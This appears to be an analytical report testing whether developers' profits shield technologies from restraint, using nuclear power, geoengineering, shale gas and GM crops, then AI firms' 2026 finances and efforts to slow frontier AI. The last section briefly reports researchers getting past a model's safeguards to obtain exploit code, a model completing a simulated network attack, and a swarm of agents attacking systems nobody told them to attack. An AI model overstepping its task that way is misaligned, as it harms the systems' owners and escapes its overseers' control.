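In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop a 50-year-old requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The maximum doses for workers and the public would not change. But the commission also wants to let a plant's emissions expose a hypothetical person living at its boundary to more radiation, up from 10 millirem a year, about the dose from a chest X-ray, to 25. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC expects actual doses to stay far below the limits, and that Lyman would rather improve the requirement than abolish it. Katy Huff, a former senior energy official, had expected the NRC to clarify the requirement, not scrap it.

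More states, including Illinois and New Jersey, have lifted their bans since the technology companies arrived. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) attributes these repeals partly to rising electricity demand, but also to climate goals and the hope of new jobs. According to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*, New Jersey's governor argued when she signed the repeal that more supply would bring down costs.

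AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* claims that the nuclear revival serves AI's demand for power almost exclusively. The dates make that hard to believe. Demand from data centres more plausibly accelerated a change that climate policy, fear of Russia and public opinion had already begun. Even the later changes may have another cause, since a president hostile to regulation took office in January 2025. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) treats the loosening of nuclear regulation as part of an AI arms race, which would make national rivalry as important as profit.

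The companies' own behaviour also suggests that their money plays a limited role. Pendleton and Schuessler found that the companies prefer to buy power and have not financed a fleet of new reactors. The announced projects would together produce about 102 terawatt-hours a year, less than a fifth of a mid-range forecast of data centres' demand in 2035. Microsoft, Amazon and others have sought or received permits to burn gas at their own sites, which is quicker than waiting for a reactor and gives them less reason to fight for nuclear power.

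One of the contracts pays a reactor's owner for some of its climate benefit, which usually earns no income. Meta is buying clean energy credits from the Clinton plant in Illinois, which its owner had planned to close in 2027 for financial reasons. The credits let Meta count the plant's carbon-free power towards its own climate target, although it will not use the electricity. The owner still receives no payment for the cleaner air.

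People who live near a proposed reactor may still resist it. Dalton (2026) reports in *US Support For 'Greater Emphasis' On Nuclear Is Highest To Date* that a record 46% of Americans told Gallup in 2026 that the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power, but most did not want a reactor in their own area. The Carnegie Endowment warns in *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) that communities may oppose plants that bring them risks but few direct economic benefits.

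### Solar geoengineering

The most discussed form of geoengineering would use aircraft to spread tiny particles in the stratosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight back into space. AI Impacts estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, compared with the benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year mentioned earlier. Side effects, such as weaker sunlight for solar panels and perhaps crops, might cost up to another $100 billion.

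A company that captured 2.2% of $1 trillion, the average share Nordhaus estimated, would receive $22 billion a year and could easily cover the cost. But it could not charge for cooling the planet, because people who refused to pay would be cooled too. AI Impacts looked for anyone else with a reason to act alone. Coastal cities could protect themselves as cheaply with sea walls. Oil companies might want to save their market, but the plan would use up much of their profit and might drive away customers. The best candidate was a large country, which might gain around $10 billion a year.

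Geoengineering has been easy to restrain, as the capture hypothesis predicts. Scientists observed a taboo on publishing about it until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. But most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering, which made research hard to fund, and small campaign groups objected to particular experiments. By March 2023 researchers had twice planned outdoor tests of stratospheric particles, and neither had gone ahead. AI Impacts thinks this lack of testing explains why no government has tried geoengineering.

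In 2012 a British team cancelled one of those tests, partly because people connected with the project had applied for a patent on the technology. The team had planned to pump water through a hose held up by a balloon, to test equipment that could later carry particles. The sums involved were tiny, but the possibility of private gain made the experiment harder to defend.

Private companies have since entered the field. In 2022 Make Sunsets, a venture-funded American start-up, began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and selling "cooling credits" to pay for them. It launched its first balloons in Mexico, whose government responded in January 2023 by announcing that it would prohibit such experiments. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle. It hopes to patent the particle and sell its services to governments,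 which would give it a way to charge for cooling the planet.

Restraint has grown since investors put money in. In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to change the weather or dim the sun, and Florida and Louisiana passed similar bans in 2025. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is weak. Many supporters of the bans believe that aircraft are already spraying the population with chemicals, a conspiracy theory much older than either company. The $60 million invested is also trivial compared with what a government contract might be worth. A better test would be a government contract that gave the company billions of dollars to lose.

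Some reasons to hold back also have nothing to do with money. Hands Off Mother Earth's *Geoengineering 101*, a campaign document, warns that dimming the sun could have severe effects on several continents at once. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) argues that present systems of government are not fit to manage planetary-scale changes. If large countries are waiting for better evidence or an agreement on who decides, a company that profits from selling the technology might not change their minds.

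### Shale gas

Companies extract shale gas by fracking, which means pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to crack it. The method can pollute water and cause small earthquakes. In the United States, a landowner usually owns the gas below the surface unless a previous owner sold the rights separately. A company that wants the gas has to sign a lease with the owner and pay them a royalty, typically at least one eighth of the revenue. In much of Europe the gas belongs to the state, so a farmer who lives next to a drilling site may receive no royalty.

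Suppose a well produces gas worth $15 million over its life. At a royalty of one eighth, American landowners receive $1,875,000, and someone who owns 100 of the 640 acres that the well drains gets about $293,000. In 2013 the British industry offered communities £100,000 (about $160,000 at the time) for each exploratory site and 1% of the revenue from any production. For the same well, that comes to $310,000 for the whole community, only slightly more than the one American landowner gets. If 1,000 households share it, each receives $310.

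The economists Jason Brown, Timothy Fitzgerald and Jeremy Weber estimated that private owners received $39 billion in oil and gas royalties from six major American shale regions in 2014. Drilling boomed in Texas, Pennsylvania and several other states. France banned fracking in 2011, before anyone had established how much gas the country had, and Bulgaria followed in 2012. England allowed a little exploration but stopped it in November 2019 after drilling caused earthquakes near Blackpool.

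This comparison doesn't support the capture hypothesis in its original form, though people often use it to show that private profit protects a technology. Gas companies could hope to profit on both continents. In 2012 gas sold for about three times as much in Britain as in the United States, so a productive British well would have brought in more money. The biggest difference was how many local people shared in the income. Landowners supported fracking for much the same reason that Stigler's farmers supported trucks.

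Surveys suggest that payment affects opinions of drilling. Jeffrey Jacquet reported in 2012 that landowners in northern Pennsylvania who had gas leases viewed drilling more favourably than those who didn't. Jill Kriesky and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2013 in two neighbouring Pennsylvania counties. However, people who already like the gas industry are more likely to sign a lease, so some of the difference may have existed before anyone got paid.

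A better comparison is land where one person owns the surface and another owns the gas. The surface owner lives with the trucks and noise but gets no royalty, often because somebody sold the gas rights decades before fracking. In a 2015 study of West Virginia, Alan Collins and Kofi Nkansah found that surface owners who didn't own the gas viewed drilling more negatively than those who did. Both groups faced the same kind of drilling, in the same state and under the same laws. But the owners who had kept their gas rights might have differed in other ways, such as by coming from families that had held the land for longer.

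Royalties are not always enough to prevent restrictions on fracking. New York has the same kind of gas-bearing rock as Pennsylvania and the same private ownership, but it stopped approving large-scale fracking in 2008 and announced a permanent ban in 2014. Andrew Boslett, Todd Guilfoos and Corey Lang compared house prices on the two sides of the border and estimated that the New York properties most likely to have seen drilling lost about 23% of their value because of the moratorium. But most New Yorkers lived far from the gas and had no royalties to lose, and many of them drank water from areas where companies wanted to drill.

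Poland's experience is a reason to doubt that ownership explains Europe's lack of shale gas. The state owned the gas there too, yet the government strongly supported drilling because it wanted to buy less gas from Russia. Exxon and Chevron explored and then left after disappointing results. European shale is often harder to exploit than American shale, and Europe is more densely populated and has fewer drilling rigs available. If British or French wells would also have been disappointing, the industry may have lost little from the bans there, and its failure to prevent them is weaker evidence about its strength.

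### Genetically modified crops

Seed companies began selling genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. The most successful kinds either survive a weedkiller or produce a protein, called Bt, that kills insects. José Falck-Zepeda, Greg Traxler and Robert Nelson studied who benefited from Bt cotton in the United States that year. They calculated a total benefit of about $240 million worldwide.

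| Who gained from American Bt cotton, 1996 | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| American farmers | 59% | $142 million |
| Monsanto and its seed partner | 26% | $62 million |
| American consumers | 9% | $22 million |
| The rest of the world | 6% | $14 million |

The inventors of Golden Rice, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, did not intend to make money from it. They announced it in 2000 as a remedy for vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills large numbers of children in poor countries. The rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The company that became Syngenta obtained the commercial rights but licensed the rice free to farmers in developing countries who earn less than $10,000 a year.

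American farmers now plant genetically modified seed on more than 90% of their maize, soya and cotton land, and by 2019 farmers worldwide were growing modified crops on about 190 million hectares. By contrast, activists destroyed a field trial of Golden Rice in the Philippines in 2013. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for planting, but in April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing a lack of scientific certainty about the rice's safety.

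The Philippines had allowed farmers to plant Bt maize, a commercial product, since 2002. A later case there suggests that commercial interests may have helped protect the maize from restraint. In December 2015 the Supreme Court stopped field trials of a Bt aubergine developed at a public university. It also struck down the regulations for approving all modified crops, which threatened future permits for maize. CropLife, the seed and pesticide makers' trade association, had joined the case on the university's side. The government issued new regulations within about three months, and in July 2016 the court reversed its decision because the trials had already finished. But the 2024 ruling on Golden Rice revoked the aubergine's permit too.

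This fits the hypothesis quite well, but Filipinos mostly feed modified maize to animals and eat rice and aubergines themselves. India also treated two crops differently, though the same company had helped to develop both for sale. It approved Bt cotton in 2002, and farmers soon planted it almost everywhere, but in 2010 the government blocked Bt aubergine. Whether people eat the crop explains that difference better than profit does.

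Golden Rice was also late for technical reasons. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and researchers did not produce a far richer one until 2005. A leading variety then yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in Asia, argue that the rice wasn't ready and that its supporters blamed activists too much.

That dispute affects estimates of the harm caused by the delay. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that the Indian government must have expected at least $199 million a year in harm from Golden Rice for waiting to make sense. They took this figure as a measure of the influence of the rice's opponents. They also estimated that a decade's delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone. But they treated the rice as available from the early 2000s. If it was not ready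 for farmers until ten years later, opposition caused much less of the loss.

Other crops have succeeded although nobody sold them for much profit. In the 1990s a virus was destroying Hawaii's papayas, and university and government scientists developed a resistant variety. Growers received the seed free in 1998 and planted it on most of their land within a few years. Bangladesh approved a Bt aubergine in 2013, and public agencies distributed the seed. Nigeria approved an insect-resistant cowpea in 2019, containing a gene donated by its owner. All three count against the idea that a technology needs profitable makers to survive its critics.

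The papaya and aubergine differ from Golden Rice in what they offer the farmer. A grower whose papayas are dying, or who sprays aubergines every few days, has a strong reason to demand the new seed. Golden Rice gives the grower at best the same harvest, in a colour customers may not like. Its main beneficiaries are small children, who cannot lobby. As with shale gas, who makes the technology seems to matter less than whether somebody nearby with political influence gains from it.

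The prediction about makers' profits fails most clearly in Europe. The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998, although some of the world's largest seed companies wanted to sell them there. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules. Approvals for import resumed, and European farmers now feed their animals large amounts of modified soya. But they rarely plant modified crops. In 2015 the Union let its members ban cultivation of approved crops, and more than half did. The only modified crop still grown there commercially is one kind of maize, mostly in Spain, where the insect it resists does serious damage.

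Gregory Graff and David Zilberman suggested in 2004 that private interests helped produce this result. European companies sold a large share of the world's pesticides, which the new American seeds threatened to replace, so they had less reason than Monsanto to defend the crops. In terms of the lobbying contest, opponents had more at stake in Europe. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because European voters were hostile anyway. In Britain, modified soya arrived during the crisis over BSE, a fatal cattle disease that officials had wrongly said posed no danger to people.

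### Benefits that consumers can see

A rival explanation is that people accept a risky technology when they can see what they get from it, whatever its makers earn. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg used this idea to explain why Europeans accept medicines made by genetic engineering but reject the crops. A diabetic who injects insulin from modified bacteria notices the benefit every day. Food made from modified soya tastes no better and is no more nutritious, though it may be slightly cheaper. In the cotton example, American consumers received only 9% of the gains, too little to notice when buying a shirt.

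Survey evidence supports part of this argument. In 2004, George Gaskell and colleagues analysed a survey of Europeans and found that many people who rejected genetically modified food did so because they saw no benefit in it, not because they had weighed its risks against its benefits. Reassuring such people about safety would change few minds. However, the survey only shows what people told interviewers, and people who dislike a product for other reasons may also deny that it is useful.

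Shoppers have also bought genetically modified food when it was cheaper. In 1996 two British supermarkets began selling a purée made from modified tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. It sold well until a public controversy over modified food began in 1998, and the shops withdrew it the following year. John Knight and colleagues later set up roadside stalls in six countries, offering ordinary fruit labelled as organic, ordinary, or genetically modified and free of sprays. Many customers chose the fruit labelled as modified when it was the cheapest. The purée's withdrawal suggests that a visible benefit may win customers without protecting the product once opponents organise.

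Visible benefits and profits are hard to separate because companies can charge more for a product whose advantages are obvious. The useful cases are products that have one without the other. Weedkiller-resistant soya earned its makers a lot and offered shoppers almost nothing. Americans accepted it and Europeans mostly refused to grow it, so neither profit nor visible benefit explains the outcome in both places. Golden Rice offered a large benefit to the people who would eat it and no profit to its inventors, and it stalled. That favours the capture hypothesis, unless the benefit was not visible. A child who avoids blindness because of a change in diet looks like any other healthy child, and the family may never know that the rice made a difference.

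The nuclear case also fits poorly with the visible-benefit explanation. Electricity from a reactor is identical to electricity from a coal plant, and nobody can identify the people saved by cleaner air. Yet support for more nuclear plants rose by 14 percentage points between 2020 and 2023. People may have come to value nuclear power's climate benefits, which they could learn about but not see.

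## How much of AI's value its developers capture

AI companies' finances are partly public, whereas what the makers of Golden Rice or a cloned human might have earned is mostly guesswork. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has given investors figures that soon reached the press. Both companies' sales are growing very fast, but neither makes much profit, and a far larger sum goes to the company that sells them chips.

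### Revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in three months, to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). At these rates the two companies would together take in about $107 billion a year.

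Adding their revenues gives a slightly rough total, because they count some sales differently. Both sell models through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer can record either $100 or $80. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic records the full amount for some of these sales, while OpenAI subtracts the cloud company's share.

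Whether Anthropic makes a profit also depends on how profit is measured. It told investors that it was profitable in the third quarter on an adjusted basis that leaves out some costs, but 24/7 Wall St. reported an operating loss of $567 million. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found a bigger gap for the first half of the year. The official result was a loss of $80 billion, mostly because of a change in the value of the company's convertible notes (loans that lenders can exchange for shares). Excluding that change and other non-cash costs, Anthropic made $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion.

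OpenAI is much further from a profit. Its adjusted operating loss was about $10.9 billion in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion*, 2026), and it spent more than $2 for every dollar it took in. The loss was $10.1 billion the quarter before (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026).

Investors are paying for growth. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November. It has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The $81 billion in the title is recent revenue projected over a full year, so the commitments equal about eleven years of sales at that rate.

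### Asking people what they would accept to give AI up

Many people use AI without paying, so sales don't show what it is worth to them. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would accept to go without it. They estimated that Americans gained $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024 (2025 newspaper article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion of US revenue from it that year.

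Each person in these surveys receives one randomly chosen offer of money to give up all AI tools for a month, and says whether they would accept it. Because the offers vary, the answers show how many users would refuse each sum. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that the answers measure what people gain on top of the price, because subscribers who give up AI also stop paying for it.

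Slides by Collis give the answers behind the 2024 estimate. About 56% of users would have refused $1, 42% would have refused $20 and 12% would have refused $400. The average value is the sum of the shares refusing at each successive dollar. For example, the share falls from 27.5% at $150 to 12.2% at $400. It averages about 20% over that range, so those 250 dollars add about $50 to the average value.

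| Range of offers | Average share refusing | Contribution to average value |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $20 | 48% | $9.5 |
| $20 to $55 | 35% | $12.3 |
| $55 to $150 | 28% | $26.6 |
| $150 to $400 | 20% | $49.6 |
| Total | | $98 |

The national figure is then:

82.3 million users × $98 × 12 months = $97 billion a year

Half of this total comes from the table's last range, so the total depends heavily on how a minority of users answered a hypothetical question about large sums. People may exaggerate when no money will change hands, but the calculation ignores any value above $400.

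*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with offers of up to $500. The average value per user rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the total rose from $116 billion to $172 billion a year. But the median in March was only about $11, so half of users would have given up AI for a month for that much or less. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion because more people were using AI, although the average had fallen slightly since March.

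### Three capture shares

Dividing developers' revenue by the sum of revenue and users' surplus gives a rough capture share.

| Period | Revenue | Users' surplus | Revenue as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7 billion (US) | $97 billion (US) | 7% |
| 2025 | $14 billion (worldwide, consumers only) | $116 billion (US) | 11% |
| Late 2026, yearly rate | $107 billion (worldwide, Anthropic and OpenAI) | $183 billion (US) | 37% |

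The 11% is an upper limit because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used worldwide revenue, taken from a July 2025 forecast. They had no reliable estimate of American revenue alone.

The 37% is far too high because the surveys measure the surplus of individual Americans only, while the revenue also comes from businesses and people abroad. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and OpenAI's president said in November 2026 that businesses now provide most of its revenue too. If business customers and people abroad gain another $1 trillion a year, a hypothetical figure, the share drops to 8%. Reaching the 2.2% that Nordhaus estimated for the average innovation would take a gain of about $4.6 trillion a year.

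The surveys also leave out benefits to people who don't use AI themselves, such as patients who receive a medicine that AI helped discover, so developers probably capture an even smaller share of AI's value.

All three figures are based on revenue, whereas Nordhaus counted only profit beyond a normal return on investment. By his measure, the developers' share is currently negative.

### Falling prices and free rivals

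A developer cannot charge a high price for the same capability for long. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs a customer $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and about half a cent in two. If the work is worth $10 to the customer, the developer's revenue would fall from 10% of the work's value to less than 1% in the first year.

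Suppose a developer captures half the value of a new model at first, and this share then shrinks 13-fold a year. With Nordhaus's assumptions about growth and discounting, the developer would capture 1.3% of the model's lifetime value. This estimate is probably too low, because customers use more of a service when it gets cheaper, but it shows that even a very strong initial position may be worth little if it lasts only a few months.

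Competition is one reason customers receive so much of the benefit. Respondents to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey used an average of 2.6 AI products, and there was no detectable difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI. This suggests that the products are close substitutes for most people. Someone who would refuse $400 to give up all AI tools might switch from one to another for very little.

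Open-weight models also limit what developers can charge. Anyone can download such a model and run it without paying its developer. The best ones are some months behind the leading commercial models, so commercial developers can charge much more than the cost of computing only for what their models do better. Chip makers still get paid, because users need computers to run open-weight models.

Lower prices have not reduced total revenue. If Anthropic's customers had kept buying last year's capability at a thirteenth of the price, they would have needed about 160 times as much of it to account for the company's twelvefold revenue growth. It seems more likely that most of them moved to better models that had not yet become cheap. A developer can capture a tiny share of each model's eventual value and still earn a lot, as long as it keeps releasing better models.

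### What rivals cannot easily copy

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's framework to generative AI. They judged patents to be of little use, because researchers at Google published the basic design of modern language models in 2017 and many ideas in the field may be too abstract to patent. Secrecy works better, since companies can hide a model's parameters, its training data and the methods they used to refine it, and much of the skill involved in training comes from experience that nobody has written down. But engineers take that experience with them when they change jobs, so Azoulay and colleagues did not expect secrecy to keep competitors out for long.

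They thought control of complementary assets would matter more. A company needs computing power to train a model and run it for customers, and it benefits from private data and from many users whose conversations help improve the next model. Their list also included safety procedures and ways of measuring performance. They compared the situation with insulin, where Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market more than twenty years after patents on their formulas expired.

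Computing power has become a much larger barrier since Azoulay and colleagues wrote. Their example was Meta's plan to have 350,000 advanced chips by the end of 2024, for about $10 billion. Anthropic's commitments are 90 times as large. A new company would struggle to raise that much, though it might need less if it only wanted to match what the leaders could do a year earlier.

Distribution is a weaker advantage for the developers, because other companies control part of it. Businesses that already use Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud can buy AI models there, and the cloud company can keep some of the payment. But OpenAI has a very large audience of its own. About 81% of respondents in the March 2026 survey used ChatGPT. In February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to ChatGPT users, and by August these were on track to bring in $1 billion a year. Advertising lets a developer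 earn money from users who would never pay for a subscription.

Azoulay and colleagues predicted that a few companies would control the leading models, while newcomers would build applications on top of them. They saw one likely exception, in which a large company such as Meta would give models away to weaken its rivals. The prediction looks partly right, since a few companies do lead, but open-weight models are close enough behind to limit what the leaders can charge. OpenAI's losses also show that leading doesn't guarantee a profit while companies are spending heavily to stay ahead.

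The answers behind the 2024 estimate give some idea of what a developer without rivals could earn. Suppose people would pay as much to keep AI as they would demand to give it up. At $20 a month, 42% of users would pay, so the developer would collect $8.42 per user, or 9% of the average value of $98. At $150 a month, 27.5% would pay and it would collect $41 per user, or 42%. (People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay for it, so both amounts are too high.) The low share therefore seems to come largely from competition, and it could rise if competition weakened.

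A developer could also stop selling its best model and use it only internally. If a model can design a drug worth billions of dollars, a customer might pay only a few thousand dollars for the computing and then patent the drug. A developer that designed the drug itself would own the patent. Keeping the model private would also stop rivals from studying what it produces. However, keeping it private raises the developer's share partly by reducing how much everyone else gains, and fewer people would defend a model that has no customers.

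### Chip makers, cloud companies and customers

The table gives the newest results for three companies in the AI business.

| Company | What it sells | Quarterly revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion profit |
| Anthropic | Models | $16.8 billion | $0.6 billion operating loss |
| OpenAI | Models | $10 billion | $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss |

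Nvidia's profit for the quarter (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026) was more than twice the two developers' combined revenue. Data centres bought 93% of what it sold, so Nvidia has little other revenue to rely on if demand for AI chips drops.

Adding up the revenues of different layers counts some money more than once. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion revenue on computing. That money became revenue for the companies that run its data centres, which had spent part of their own revenue on chips. Adding up profits avoids this double counting. Subtracting the two developers' losses from Nvidia's profit leaves about $54 billion for the quarter, although the three companies measured their results differently. As with the CAT scanner, the inventors' earnings are a poor guide to what all the makers of the technology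 earn together.

Some of Nvidia's profit comes from investors rather than users. When OpenAI spends $2 for each dollar it takes in, its shareholders and lenders supply the difference, and part of that pays for chips. If this funding stopped, Nvidia's profit would fall even if people valued AI as much as before.

Cloud companies have reason to defend AI because they sell computing to its developers and own stakes in them. Amazon recorded a paper gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

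Other businesses use the models to run their own operations or to build products for sale. Their earnings from AI are hard to estimate, but many now spend a lot on it. By mid-2026 Anthropic had 11,900 business customers that each paid more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. These customers are more like the farmers who owned trucks, or the growers who relied on pesticides, than the scattered public in Olson's theory. Each may have enough at stake to complain to a politician, even if Anthropic makes no profit on the sale.

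A general limit on AI would hurt all these companies, but a narrower rule could help some and hurt others. A ban on publishing powerful open-weight models, for instance, would reduce cheap competition for Anthropic and OpenAI. But it would hurt anyone who had built a product on those models, and perhaps Nvidia, if fewer companies bought chips to run them.

### A small share of a very large amount

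Even if AI developers capture only a few per cent of AI's value, they take in far more than the makers of most technologies that governments have restrained.

| Technology | Makers' sales |
|---|---|
| Lead additive for petrol, 1930s | Almost $0.3 billion a year |
| CFCs worldwide, 1988 | About $2.4 billion a year |
| COVID-19 vaccines, at early contract prices | $32 billion to $215 billion over 23 months |
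| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, late 2026 | About $107 billion a year |
| Nvidia's data centre chips, late 2026 | About $430 billion a year |
| Fossil fuels | Trillions of dollars a year |

Adjusting for inflation would roughly triple the CFC figure and multiply the lead figure by more than twenty, but both would still be below $10 billion. Fossil fuels are the only technology in the table with larger sales than AI, and governments have barely restrained them.

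AI looks fairly ordinary if the ease of restraining a technology depends on the share of its value that developers capture, but it is one of the hardest technologies in history to restrain if the total amount they capture matters. The lobbying contest described earlier gives reason to think the total matters, unless AI's organised opponents also have more to lose as it becomes more valuable. They might, if AI threatens the income of large professions or established industries.

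Investors also expect more than present sales suggest. Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). If investors want a 10% annual return and expect profits to grow by 3% a year indefinitely, the company would need to earn $105 billion a year starting now to justify that valuation, or about $170 billion a year if the profits began in five years. By comparison, the owners of Ethyl, which made the lead additive, sold the whole company in 1962 for $200 million, roughly $2 billion in today's money.

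The valuation is very uncertain. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the share price rose as high as $114.99 on the first day of trading, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, then fell to about $95 by the afternoon. Investors may be overestimating how much value the company will keep, as they did with internet companies during the dot-com boom, but the profits they expect still give them a reason to oppose restrictions now.

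Anthropic's suppliers also have a large stake in its sales, even where they own none of its shares. Anthropic must pay for about $441 billion of computing whether or not it uses it. If a government banned its products, its cash of roughly $200 billion would not cover the bill. Shareholders could lose their whole investment, and suppliers, which include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, might never receive the rest of their money.

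AI may also be worth much more to a government than the developer charges, because having better AI than its rivals could give a country an advantage in war, espionage or cyber defence. A government that saw AI as France saw nuclear power might keep paying for it even if every developer went bankrupt.

Strategic value of this kind is hard to express as a capture share. Suppose two rival countries would each pay $100 billion a year to be ahead of the other. Their combined willingness to pay is $200 billion a year, but neither gains an advantage if they stay level. The world may then get nothing for the money, though each government would still have a strong reason not to stop alone.

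## Attempts to slow frontier AI, and what the hypothesis implies for them

If large sums of money protect a technology, AI developers should be winning most disputes about restraint. In June 2026, however, the US government made one of the richest developers withdraw its two strongest models, though only for 19 days. Congress passed no law to slow AI, but by November several leading developers were asking for one.

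### The June export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos went to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

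The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had a lot to lose from the order that its researchers' findings led to.

Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models, quicker warnings about misuse, and computing power for official research. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got both models back the next day.

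Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day, so losing all of it for 19 days would have cost $2.4 billion. The actual loss was probably far smaller, because the models had been available for only three days and customers could return to older ones. Anthropic therefore had less to lose by making concessions than by fighting for a long time. The episode is good evidence that a government can interrupt sales of a lucrative product, but weak evidence that it could sustain a ban that threatened most of a developer's income.

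The order also helped a competitor. Cody (2026) objected in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the order left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale. In one of ten attempts, that model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. An industry is less likely to unite against a restriction that benefits some of its members.

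Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. It received permission for a general launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the president's executive order of 2 June had called the government's testing programme voluntary and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that the order had created an involuntary licensing system in practice. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that the government still had not published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

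The June controls may not have been restraint in the sense used here. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic over the safeguards the company wanted on military uses of Claude, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials mainly wanted to hurt the company. The later limits on GPT-5.6 make retaliation less convincing as a full explanation, since OpenAI was on better terms with the government.

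### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Many such employees own shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them money. But the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later, which would cost them little now.

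In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make their models safer. The heads of several rival companies supported him, and on 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

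On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, or from training it or using it internally. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

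Other companies made similar requests on the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. The article also reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

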